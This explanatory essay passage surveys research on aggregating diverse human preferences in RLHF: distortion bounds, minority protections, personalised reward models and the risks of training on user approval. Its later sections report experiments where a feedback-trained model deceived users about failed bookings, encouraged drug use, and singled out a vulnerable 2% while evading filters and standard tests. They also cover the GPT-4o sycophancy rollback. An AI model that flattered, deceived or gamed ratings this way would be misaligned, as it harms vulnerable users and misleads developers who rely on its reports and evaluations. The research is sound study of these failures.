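So far, each student has always picked the answer they value more. If people sometimes pick the answer they value less, and do so more often when the two are close in value, we can infer something about how much they care from their inconsistency. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each person chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, with η times the person's own utility in place of the reward model's score. The number η, which is the same for everyone, measures how consistently people pick what they value more. At η = 1, high-income students pick A 52% of the time and low-income students 27%. A wins only 47% of comparisons overall, so training correctly favours B. At η = 10, high-income students pick A 73% of the time and low-income students almost never do. A wins 58% of comparisons overall, so training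 wrongly favours A again.

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by "distortion", the worst-case ratio of the best achievable mean utility to the mean utility a method achieves. In the student example, the ratio is 0.92/0.80 = 1.15 when training favours A.

It can be much higher. Suppose 4.8% of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.01. At η = 10, every answer wins half of its comparisons against every other answer. The special answer has a mean utility of about 0.048, five times that of any other. But if each person makes only one comparison, no method can identify it, so with many possible answers a method will usually miss it.

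More generally, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method using one comparison per person can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) × (1 + e^−η) / (1 − e^−η)

This is about 1.08 at η = 1 and 5 at η = 10. Since distortion is a ratio, it can be large even when the difference in mean utility is small. In the example with the special answer, that difference is less than 0.04.

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) achieves this limit. It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in more than half of comparisons, rather than giving each answer a single score. RLHF can do far worse, because its penalty for moving away from the starting model can keep it among answers that the reward model has ranked badly.

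Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three answers, a, b and c. Most comparisons involve c, but the starting model almost never gives it. Fitting the comparisons with c well makes the reward model rank b above a, although a has much higher mean utility. The penalty keeps the assistant from switching to c, so it gives b. The resulting distortion grows exponentially with η.

This result requires a mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the starting model tends to give. Gölz and colleagues left open how well RLHF does when the two match. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) addresses that question for a version of RLHF that limits how extreme rewards can be. Haghtalab co-wrote both papers.

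B measures the mismatch as an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the comparisons and its frequency in the starting model's output. B is about 2.3 if the frequencies differ by a factor of up to 10, and about 6.9 if they differ by a factor of up to 1,000. In a representative range of penalties, the worst-case distortion grows roughly in proportion to η × B, not exponentially with η. If there is no mismatch, the worst-case distortion is within a constant factor of the best that any method can guarantee.

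The plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that diverse user preferences alone do not usually cause RLHF to break down. This is more reassuring for developers who collect comparisons of the starting model's own answers, as in the basic recipe for RLHF, than for those who reuse old comparisons of a very different model's answers. Even without this mismatch, the guarantee weakens as η grows, and it covers only the average user, so a minority could still do badly.

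*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to particular groups. An assistant with user accounts often has some information about each user, so it can give different people different answers. The developer specifies in advance a set of groups, which may overlap. Given enough data, the paper's method, GLHF, achieves the same limit as NLHF within every group at once, even if each person makes only one comparison.

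Training a separate policy for every combination of groups would be impractical because 20 overlapping groups can produce more than a million combinations. GLHF instead trains one policy that takes group membership as an input. The data it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, though small groups require a larger sample. In a test using people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08 with GLHF and 1.28 with NLHF.

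This would help low-income students if the developer had defined groups by income and the assistant knew each student's income, which some may not want to disclose. The guarantee does not cover groups the developer did not define.

The results differ mainly in what they assume:

| Result | Method | Main assumption | Worst-case distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gölz and colleagues | Any | One comparison per person, same policy for everyone | At least about η/2 for large η |
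| Gölz and colleagues | NLHF | Any mismatch allowed | About η/2 for large η |
| Gölz and colleagues | RLHF | Any mismatch allowed | Can grow exponentially with η |
| Oko and colleagues | RLHF with limited rewards | Mismatch of at most B | Roughly proportional to η × B |
| Brodkey and colleagues | GLHF | Known groups, which can receive different answers | About η/2 within each group for large η |

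All of them assume that people follow the Bradley-Terry model with the same η. If some people choose more carefully than others, the same win rates could reflect different strengths of preference.

### What each method guarantees a minority

A developer who cares about minorities may not want to maximise the average. Max-min methods maximise the utility of the worst-off group. If such a method had to pick one answer for all the students, it would pick B, because the worst-off group gets 0.9 from B and 0 from A.

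A max-min method protects even a tiny minority, sometimes by making everyone else much worse off. Suppose 99% of people value one answer at 1 and another at 0.2, while the remaining 1% value them at 0 and 0.1. The method picks the second answer, which lowers mean utility from 0.99 to about 0.2 to give the minority an extra 0.1. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a less drastic option, which maximises average utility while limiting how much any person or group may lose. Max-min protection is a special case of this.

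Both approaches need information that ordinary comparisons often lack. Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in their survey that one comparison per person cannot distinguish a population in which nobody cares from one split evenly between strong, opposite preferences. Under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the different types of preference and how common they are.

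Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, instead offer minorities a share of the output. They group people by their favourite answer and aim to give each group's favourite a probability of at least a certain fraction of the group's share of the population. Their method does not require data on who belongs to which group. It calculates each answer's lowest win rate against any other answer. The share of people whose favourite is that answer cannot exceed this rate, because they would vote for it in every comparison. The method then gives answers with probabilities proportional to these limits.

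For the students, the limits are 80% for A and 20% for B, so the assistant chooses between them at random in those proportions, without knowing who is asking. A low-income student therefore has only a 20% chance of hearing about the grant, which makes a proportional share of the output a weak guarantee for people who need one particular answer. High-income students get A 80% of the time, even though they would have been happy enough with B. Mean utility is 0.824, well below the 0.92 that B alone would provide.

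It makes more sense for film recommendations, because people may enjoy some variety. Kim and colleagues tested their method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Every group's favourite received at least 49% of its proportional share, whereas under RLHF and NLHF at least one group's favourite was never recommended. However, people preferred the method's recommendation to a random film in 60% of comparisons, compared with 78% for RLHF. This conflict is unavoidable because a method that always chooses the answer that beats every other by majority vote cannot also reserve a share for minorities.

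The proportional method also limits the gain from misreporting. A group that makes up 20% of raters cannot raise its favourite's probability above 60%, however it lies. In the film experiment, under a version of the method that leaned somewhat towards majority favourites, lying raised the probability of a group's favourite film by less than 0.001 on average, compared with 0.061 under RLHF.

A third option preserves the disagreement in the reward itself. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train several reward functions, each with its own weight. For each pair of answers, the functions that score one answer higher should have a combined weight equal to the share of people who prefer it. In the student example, functions that score A higher would have 80% of the weight, and those that score B higher would have 20%. The training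 data has to show how raters split on each pair, but it doesn't have to identify them.

What the minority gets depends on how the developer uses these functions. If the assistant picks one at random, low-income students are no better off than under the proportional method. If it shows one answer from each function, every student sees the grant information. It could also let students choose a function, though a student who has never heard of the grant may not know which to pick.

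A small set of functions is enough for a good approximation, and Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues show that a developer can remove extreme ones without losing much accuracy. They call a function extreme if it disagrees with people much more often than the best single function does. A minority's views can count as extreme by this measure. The function that favours B disagrees with 80% of students, while the one that favours A disagrees with only 20%. A developer who removed every function with more than three times the lowest disagreement rate would therefore remove the only one that represents low-income students.

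The table assumes that the pooled reward, mean-utility and max-min methods each pick a single answer:

| Method | What it guarantees a minority | Answer in the student example | Mean utility for low-income students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward | Nothing | A | 0 |
| Highest mean utility | Its gains and losses count in full, in proportion to its size | B | 1 |
| Max-min | The worst-off group does as well as possible | B | 1 |
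| Population-proportional | Its favourite answer gets a share of the output | A 80% of the time, B 20% | 0.2 |
| Pairwise-calibrated | Its views get a share of the reward functions | A 80% of the time and B 20%, if the assistant picks a function at random | 0.2 |

### One assistant for a household

Learning a separate reward for each person would resolve many of these conflicts, because the assistant could mention the grant only to low-income students. But sometimes everyone has to share one result. Brodkey and colleagues describe two equally common types of user who prefer different answers. Each type values its preferred answer at 1 and the other at 0. Separate answers give everyone a utility of 1, but any shared answer, or random mix of the two, gives an average of 0.5.

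Households face this problem every evening. Suppose Alice, her partner and their son share an assistant that orders one dinner for all three:

| | Alice | Her partner | Their son | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curry | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Pasta | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

If the assistant maximises mean utility, it orders curry every night and the son never gets a dinner he likes. If it uses max-min, which maximises the lowest utility in the family, it orders pasta for a single dinner. Over many dinners, it orders pasta ten nights out of eleven, which gives each of them an average utility of about 0.64. A limit on harm could lead to a mix between these two. If the family decides that nobody's average should fall below 0.3, the assistant can order pasta three nights a week and curry on the other four.

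The assistant can identify each user and question them repeatedly, so it has much better information than a developer with anonymous comparisons. But its users also have more reason to exaggerate. If the son claims that pasta is worth 1 to him, the mean reported value of pasta rises to 0.73, and an assistant that maximises that mean orders pasta every night.

Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of each outcome, and analyse two rules under which nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. One is to vote on each decision separately, which here would mean curry every night. The other, random dictatorship, is to pick one person at random and do what they want. The son would get pasta on about a third of nights. Lying could not help him, because his answer matters only when the assistant picks him. If everyone wants the same dinner,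 both rules provide it.

A household assistant that pooled everyone's ratings would also give the most influence to whoever rated the most dinners, because Bradley-Terry training weights each comparison equally, regardless of who made it. The family could give each person equal weight instead, but that is not always appropriate. If the son were allergic to something in the curry, his parents would want a limit that held every night, not just on average.

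## Learning a separate reward for each person

An assistant that answers one person at a time can avoid many of these compromises by using a personalised reward model, which takes information about the user as an input. Training a separate model for each user typically requires thousands of comparisons from that user, far more than most people would make. Researchers instead train one model on many users' comparisons, so it learns how people tend to differ. The model can then estimate a new user's preferences from a few answers.

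### Turning comparisons into a user vector

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, summarise each user as a vector, a list of numbers written z. Nobody decides in advance what the numbers mean. Their method, VPL, trains two neural networks together:

1. The encoder reads some of one user's comparisons and outputs a probability distribution for z, with a mean and a variance for each number.
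2. The program draws a z from that distribution.
3. The reward model scores answers with z as an extra input, r(x, y, z), and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the scores into predicted choices.
4. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

average log P(user's choice, given z) − β · KL(encoder's distribution for z ‖ standard distribution)

The standard distribution is the same for everyone. The KL penalty discourages the encoder from memorising each user's comparisons, and β sets its strength. The data must show which comparisons came from the same person, but VPL needs no other information about that person.

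Developers can then train an assistant that also takes z as input, so it learns to give different users different answers. The variances measure the encoder's uncertainty about a user, which helps in choosing what to ask them next.

Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so the learned scores may run from 0 to 1 for one user and from 0 to 100 for another. The second user's rewards could then dominate the assistant's training. Poddar and colleagues use a pairwise classifier to keep everyone's rewards within similar bounds. They report that VPL predicted preferences 10–25% better than earlier methods.

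### Shared features with personal weights

Factorised reward models give the user vector a simpler role. Everyone shares the same features φ, and each person has their own weights w:

r(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + …

Suppose the features are brevity and encouragement, and Alice and her partner have opposite weights:

| Answer | Brevity | Encouragement | Alice's reward (weights 2, −1) | Her partner's reward (weights −2, 1) |
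|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: short and blunt | 1 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| B: long and encouraging | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Alice scores A three points above B, so she picks A about 95% of the time, while her partner picks B just as often. If they each make the same number of comparisons, a pooled reward scores A and B equally. The factorised model predicts both people's choices well.

A developer usually has to learn the features as well as the weights. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, start with a table of which answer each user chose from each pair. They get rough features and weights using singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main patterns in a table, then adjust both to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The resulting features may not match a recognisable quality such as brevity, because many combinations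 of features and weights give the same predictions.

For a new user, the system keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights. It always asks the question whose answer it is least sure of, and it needs 10 to 20 answers. With simulated users, it outperformed an ordinary reward model after five answers. In a test with real people, its personalised responses beat GPT-4o's default responses 67% of the time.

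A few answers can still leave a user's weights very uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises earlier factorised methods because they estimate each user's weights in isolation and don't measure uncertainty. It combines factorised rewards with VPL's probabilistic approach.

### When the model ignores the user vector

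VPL can fail through posterior collapse, in which the encoder produces the same distribution for everyone and the reward model ignores z, so all users share one reward function. *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) traces this to two causes. Comparisons of complex text are noisy and hard to compress, so z is unreliable early in training. The reward model also receives the full prompt and answer, which may be enough to predict many choices without z. Once the reward model stops using z, the encoder can reduce the KL penalty to zero by giving every user the standard distribution.

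Kim and Kim test for collapse by reversing all of a user's choices to create a fictitious user with opposite tastes. When the encoder was working, this reversed the sign of its mean, μ, and left the variance almost unchanged. A collapsed encoder gave the same output for both users. Their method, swap-guided preference learning (SPL), therefore adds a penalty to training:

½[1 + cos(μ, μ_swap)] + η · ½[1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap)]

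Here ℓ is the logarithm of the variance, η balances the two terms, and the cosine is 1 for vectors in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. The first term is 0 if Alice's mean is (0.8, −0.3) and her opposite's is (−0.8, 0.3), and 1 if both have Alice's mean.

SPL also lets z follow more complicated distributions and separates information that reverses in the swap from information that does not. It gives z more influence on the reward when the evidence about a user is strong.

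The simplest test had two types of user who disagreed only about whether dogs ranked above cats. In the harder tests, each simulated user judged answers by one criterion, such as honesty or helpfulness, using scores from GPT-4. The table shows how often each method predicted the preferred answer, using Llama-3.1-8B:

| Method | Pets | Two criteria | Four criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 60.7% | 62.6% | 57.4% |
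| VPL | 75.3% | 62.7% | 57.1% |
| SPL | 100% | 63.7% | 62.2% |

With four criteria, VPL collapsed at every penalty strength tested. But preventing collapse does not guarantee useful personalisation. With two criteria, about 91% of the numbers in VPL's user vector varied between users, yet its accuracy was almost the same as a single reward's. Even SPL gained only about one percentage point with two criteria.

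### Why ordinary normalisation can favour the majority

An accurate personalised reward can still produce an assistant that serves some groups badly. Developers often train assistants with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which generates a set of answers to a prompt and compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − mean reward in the set) / standard deviation in the set

Training makes answers with a positive advantage, meaning a reward above the baseline, more likely. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, argue that this favours the majority when users with different typical rewards share a baseline. Suppose eight answers for majority users average 0.8 and two for minority users average 0.3, so the overall mean is 0.7. If one of the minority answers earns 0.5, it is well above the minority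 average, but training discourages it because it is below 0.7.

Personalized GRPO keeps a running mean and standard deviation of rewards for each preference group and uses them instead of those from the current set of answers. The minority answer's reward is then 0.2 above its group's running mean, so training encourages it.

If a set contains answers for only one user, GRPO doesn't mix groups. Comparing the answers with the group's past rewards can still help, because the whole set may be better or worse than usual. If every answer scores 0.5 and the group's average is 0.3, Personalized GRPO reinforces all the answers, while GRPO learns nothing from the set.

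Wang and colleagues also give a pass-or-fail example where groups with pass rates of 90%, 10% and 50% produce average training signals of 0.6, 0.6 and 1. They conclude that their method would even out these signals. But if the pass rates are stable, normalising by each group's own history gives the same three numbers, so the example does not support their conclusion.

Their main test asked a Qwen3-8B model to pick the next film a person had watched, using the MovieLens dataset of about 6,000 users:

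| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best- and worst-served groups |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| GRPO normalised by group within each batch | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
| VPL | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
| Personalized GRPO | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

VPL and Personalized GRPO had similar average accuracy, but the gap between groups was about twice as large with VPL. Personalized GRPO's benefit disappeared when the researchers assigned users to groups at random, so it depended on meaningful groups. Personalized GRPO also produced synthetic music reviews closer in meaning to the reference texts, raising a similarity score from 0.58 to 0.62. On real book reviews, the score rose only from 0.527 to 0.530.

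### How varied the users need to be

A system with many users may still be unable to learn how people differ. In the earlier example, suppose a third answer scores 1 for brevity and 2 for encouragement, while a fourth scores 0 for both. Alice and her partner each value these two answers equally, so the model cannot learn from their choices how these answers differ. A million more users with either set of weights would not help. But if their son gives both features a weight of 1, he values the third answer at 3 and the fourth at 0.

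Regret is the reward a user loses when the system's top choice is not the user's best answer. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) shows that, for a fixed set of users, the growth of total regret depends on whether their weight vectors together cover every direction in the features that could change which answer is best. If they do, a simple learner's total regret stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. If they do not, Kang proves that total regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions, for every learner in a broad class. That growth is slow, so personalisation could still be useful, but mistakes that reduce users' reward would never stop entirely.

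The proof also assumes that, under every reward function the learner considers possible, each user's best answer scores higher than all others by a fixed margin. Reward functions that give nearly identical scores must then have the same best answers, which seems to largely rule out the failure that the lower limit describes. In a simulation with ten users, regret levelled off well before the end of 400,000 rounds, but Kang simulated only a population that met the condition. Kang also notes that evidence for personalisation is mixed, with some studies finding that non-personalised models do as well or better.

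### New users and anonymous feedback

A system may also be used by people unlike anyone in its training data. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) studies a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, that predicts a new person's next choice from their earlier ones without retraining. The paper proves that a simplified, single-layer version can remain wrong about some people even with unlimited comparisons.

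Choices compress strong preferences. Someone who values A one point above B picks it 73% of the time, and someone who values it four points above B picks it 98% of the time. If a pick of A counts as 1 and a pick of B as −1, the first person's choices average 0.46 and the second's average 0.96. The simplified transformer multiplies such averages by fixed numbers, so if it estimates the first preference correctly, it estimates the second at about 2.1 points instead of 4. Sun and colleagues show that adding response times removes the error, because people tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger. The proof does not rule out using other methods to learn from comparisons. For example, the logistic regression that Shenfeld and colleagues use allows for this compression.

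Some datasets do not record which comparisons came from the same person. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) presents P3L, a method for handling such data in simulated driving and robot tasks. P3L represents each recorded behaviour as a vector and subtracts the rejected behaviour's vector from the preferred one's. It then uses principal component analysis to find the main directions in which these differences vary. A new user's answers determine how much weight each direction gets.

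Reversing someone's choice reverses the difference but barely changes the directions the analysis finds. The anonymous version therefore learns mostly how behaviours vary, and needs the new user's answers to determine which variations matter.

After 30 questions to a type of user absent from training, anonymous P3L predicted 78% of choices in the driving task and 94% in a reaching task. VPL predicted about 42% in both. But predicting choices did not ensure good behaviour. In a kitchen with four possible tasks, anonymous P3L predicted 72% of choices, yet the robot completed the user's preferred task only 5% of the time. When the training data included user identities, the robot succeeded 66% of the time.

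### Agents trained on user-specific tasks

Agents also have to choose among plans that are equally correct but suit different people. In Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Correctness to Preference*, the example is a one-day trip to Tokyo, which could mean museums for one user and anime for another. Their training method, PARPO, uses separate rewards for the general quality of a plan and its fit to the user. It normalises each reward separately, then adds the results:

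total advantage = w_base × quality advantage + w_pers × personal advantage

The personal advantage uses a baseline that cannot fall too far below the user's past average. Otherwise, the least bad of several unsuitable plans would look like a success.

The personal reward is also designed to separate a user's own interests from a tendency to follow the crowd. One part of the model gives more weight to choices of unpopular items, and another to choices of popular ones. Popularity is a rough guide to why someone chose an item, since a person can sincerely love a famous museum.

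On ETAPP, a benchmark for personal assistants, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with the full system scored 0.833, compared with 0.779 for the strongest competing method and 0.746 for GRPO. In tests with a 4-billion-parameter model, removing the personal reward lowered the score from 0.771 to 0.721. The evidence for separating interest from conformity is less clear, because removing just the interest component of the learned preference model lowered the score to 0.719, while turning off the whole preference model lowered it only to 0.760.

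Fifteen experts also compared answers to 20 tasks and gave PARPO the highest average score, with its largest lead on relevance to the user. The experts judged how well the answers suited other people, so their scores do not show whether those people would have enjoyed the trip.

### The debate over individual preferences

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that pooling preferences serves an average user who may not exist. Someone with minority tastes in length, formality and tone gets answers that are wrong on all three. She rejects the defence that hundreds of millions of people already use assistants trained this way and many seem satisfied, arguing that these users have nothing better to compare them with and that overall satisfaction hides the users who do badly. She also reports gains of 15–30% from personalisation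 on one benchmark, though the mixed results that Kang describes make it hard to assume similar gains elsewhere.

**Privacy.** A system can infer someone's politics, health or sexual orientation from apparently harmless preferences. Gârbacea recommends collecting less data, letting users delete their profiles, and training on people's own devices where possible. These measures reduce the risk, but an assistant still needs some information about a person to personalise its answers, even when the training data contains no names, as P3L allows.

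**Stereotyping.** In the MovieLens test, Wang and colleagues grouped people by age, gender and occupation, so a 30-year-old male programmer would share a baseline with demographically similar people, whatever his taste in films. They warn that such groups can reinforce harmful categories, and recommend letting users see their group, change it or opt out. Using a pooled model instead would treat everyone like the majority. VPL and factorised rewards use a person's own choices rather than demographics, but after only ten answers, much of what these methods assume about someone still comes from other people.

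A detailed model of someone's preferences can make them easier to manipulate, because it can reveal which arguments or emotional appeals will change what they want. Gârbacea replies that assistants trained on pooled preferences influence people too, by making them more alike. She cites a study in which prolonged use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. This is a fair objection to the idea that pooling avoids influence, but a system that can identify an individual's weaknesses still poses an added danger.

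Learning a separate reward for each person risks locking in their current preferences. Gârbacea proposes exposing users to different views, and notes that many people would prefer not to be trapped in a filter bubble. To respect that wish, an assistant would have to ask about it, because users' choices between individual answers may never reveal it.

**Harm to third parties.** A user may rate an assistant highly for helping them harass a former partner, and a reward based only on that user's ratings doesn't count the harm to the victim. Gârbacea would therefore let assistants adapt their tone, level of detail and emphasis to each user, but keep factual accuracy and protections for other people the same for everyone. Auditors could check these shared rules, which also answers the objection that nobody could audit millions of assistants that all behave differently.

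The boundary is hard to draw. Leaving the Pell Grant out of college advice could count as a change of emphasis, but it could also cause a student to lose their place. The case for individual rewards is stronger for matters such as length and tone, where mistakes are easy to notice and correct.

A personal reward also does not resolve conflicts between one person's own preferences. A model given the time of day may learn when Alice is most likely to give in and order a burger.

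## What happens when assistants are trained on user approval

Whether an assistant learns to exploit such moments depends partly on whose approval trains it. Paid raters judge answers to other people's questions, and the model usually has no information about the raters. When users rate the replies they receive, as with ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, the conversation contains clues about the person giving the rating.

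Companies have good reasons to train on these ratings. They cost nothing, they come from people who wanted the answer, and a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. But people like to hear that they are right, so training on approval can reward sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them more than the facts justify.

### Training on simulated thumbs

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this in an early controlled experiment. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and repeated a cycle:

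1. The model talks to simulated users.
2. Another language model plays the users and rates the replies.
3. Especially good ratings count as a thumbs up, and especially bad ones as a thumbs down.
4. A method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) makes replies with a thumbs up more likely and replies with a thumbs down less likely. Unlike Bradley-Terry training, it does not need two answers to the same prompt.
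5. The updated model starts the next round.

They continued until the ratings stopped rising. The experiment covered four settings:

| Setting | The simulated user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants support for a harmful desire, such as using drugs | Encourage drug use, violence or theft, sometimes with advice on how to do it |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails and the user cannot see the error | Claim that the booking succeeded, carry on as if nothing had happened, or talk the user out of the trip |
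| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks, so that more users go ahead |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Before it was trained on user approval, the model rarely did anything harmful outside the advice setting, although it already tended to agree with users' politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme.

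In the advice setting, simulated users who took the harmful action enjoyed it and rated later replies more highly. As with final reward, the ratings came from users who had already been influenced. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic. The booking setting is easier to believe, because users who cannot see that their ticket does not exist may still thank the assistant.

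None of this required planning far ahead, since the conversations lasted only one or two steps. The researchers also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much. They suspect better training methods would change this.

### Singling out 2% of users

In these first runs, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. This is plausible for a hidden booking error, which would fool almost anyone, but many people in therapy would dislike a chatbot that encouraged their addiction. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users, most of whom gave good ratings to sound advice. The rest gave good ratings to replies that encouraged their addiction, and their background information suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot.

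Even when the minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them. It encouraged their harmful desires and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

A small calculation shows why such a rare group can still affect training. Suppose that ordinary users give sound advice an average rating of 0.8 and harmful encouragement 0.1, while vulnerable users give them 0.2 and 0.9. If 2% of users are vulnerable, the average ratings are:

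sound advice for everyone: 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.788

encouragement for everyone: 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.116

encouragement for vulnerable users only: 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.802

A model trained on user approval would give sound advice if it had to treat everyone alike, but one that can tell users apart scores highest by giving harmful advice to the few who reward it. This would raise the average rating by less than 2%, which would look to the developer like an ordinary small improvement.

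The model learned to target the minority even when the background did not describe those users as gullible, as long as some difference between users correlated with their ratings.

### Safety data and filtering

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix safety data, including the HH-RLHF comparisons, into every round of training. Harmful behaviour in the therapy setting fell only slightly, even when this data made up 75% of the total.

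They then asked a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge each conversation and remove harmful ones before training. They tested several versions of this filter, including one with a longer set of principles, one with a five-point scale of harm, and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked best in every case.

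Filtering had two weaknesses. In the therapy and politics settings, the judge recognised most harmful conversations, but the borderline ones it let through were enough to teach the model harmful behaviour. In the booking and advice settings, the judge missed much of the harm. When filtering stopped the booking assistant from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, it learned to discourage people from booking, for example by mentioning the weather at their destination. Users might never suspect this, whereas they would eventually discover that a booking had failed.

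Standard public tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not reliably detect the problem either. Scores often barely changed after training on user feedback, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model's scores matched the original's. Adding safety data improved the scores but left most of the harmful behaviour in place, so a developer relying on the scores could wrongly conclude that the safety data had worked.

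The researchers also asked one of the trained models to write out its reasoning before replying. The reasoning almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had said. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but a developer who trusted it here would be wrongly reassured about the harmful replies.

### How far the simulation carries over

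The experiment shows what a training method does to a model when some users reward harmful replies. It does not measure how many real users do so, or how often. The researchers wrote the instructions for the simulated users and chose settings where they expected problems. They also trained the model almost entirely on user approval, while companies combine it with other rewards.

Further tests by Williams and colleagues make it unlikely that the result was limited to one model. The same kinds of harm emerged in Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, and preliminary runs with a different training method gave similar results. Williams and colleagues also describe a study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, published at about the same time, in which RLHF led models to persuade human evaluators that wrong answers were right. The evaluators were judging answers to factual and coding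 questions, so the study supports the general claim that models can learn to game feedback, but not the finding about vulnerable users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Six months after that experiment, OpenAI had a related problem with ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

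The update combined several changes, including ones to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the training data. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The following numbers are invented, but they show how harmless-looking changes can add up. Suppose that the main signal scores a frank answer at 0.9 and a flattering one at 0.7, while newer signals score them at 0.5 and 0.9. If the newer signals have a total weight of w, the two answers are worth:

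frank: 0.9(1 − w) + 0.5w

flattering: 0.7(1 − w) + 0.9w

The flattering answer scores higher than the frank one when w, the weight on the newer signals, is above one third. Two changes that each add 0.2 to w would pass if tested separately, because the frank answer still scores higher at w = 0.2. Together they raise w to 0.4, and the model learns to flatter.

OpenAI's checks before releasing the update included automated tests, conversations with expert testers, and an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares the results. The automated test results were generally good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the positive results from users.

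The A/B test was a weak check on this particular change because its measures included thumbs up and thumbs down, the same feedback that had just become a reward. A model that had learned to flatter people into approving would probably do well on the test.

OpenAI noticed the problem within two days of the full release, partly through user feedback. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April, and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. OpenAI published its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on Tuesday. In it, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

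The longer account announced changes to the release process:

- Problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or a bad personality, can now block a release even when the A/B test looks good.
- Release tests include sycophancy.
- Expert testers' impressions have more influence on the decision.
- Some updates may first go to volunteers who agree to give feedback.

These commitments show what OpenAI intended to do, but not how well it worked. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward, and the resulting model was more sycophantic. It is unclear how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not report the effect of removing each one separately.

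### People who hear that they are right

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how common flattery is before studying its effects on people. Across 11 leading models, AI endorsed people's actions 49% more often than humans did. Some of the test cases came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. In 2,000 cases where the forum had decided that the poster behaved badly, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

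Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model for eight turns. One version of the model endorsed their actions and the other disapproved. People who had talked to the endorsing version:

- rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, an increase of 25%
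- were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising, a decrease of 10%
- rated the replies about 9% higher in quality
- reported being 13% more likely to use the model again for similar questions

Training on those quality ratings, or on users' intention to return, would favour the version that left people less willing to apologise. In the experiments with hypothetical disputes, the effects on people's judgement were larger, and telling readers that an AI had written the reply did not protect them from these effects.

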